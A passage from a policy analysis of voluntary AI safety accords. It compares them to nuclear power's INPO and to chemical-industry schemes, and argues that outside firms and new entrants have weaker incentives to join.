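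Companies outside an AI scheme could also gain more than non-members did in chemicals. They benefit if the accord holds off a law, and they can take customers from a member that delays a model for safety. Even INPO now has trouble recruiting newcomers. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that several nuclear startups were reluctant to join in April 2026. TerraPower joined that July, the first company developing advanced reactors to do so, according to *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (Nuclear News, 2026). A startup without a running reactor has less to lose from someone else's accident than a utility with several, and a new AI developer with few customers may likewise have less to lose than an established one.
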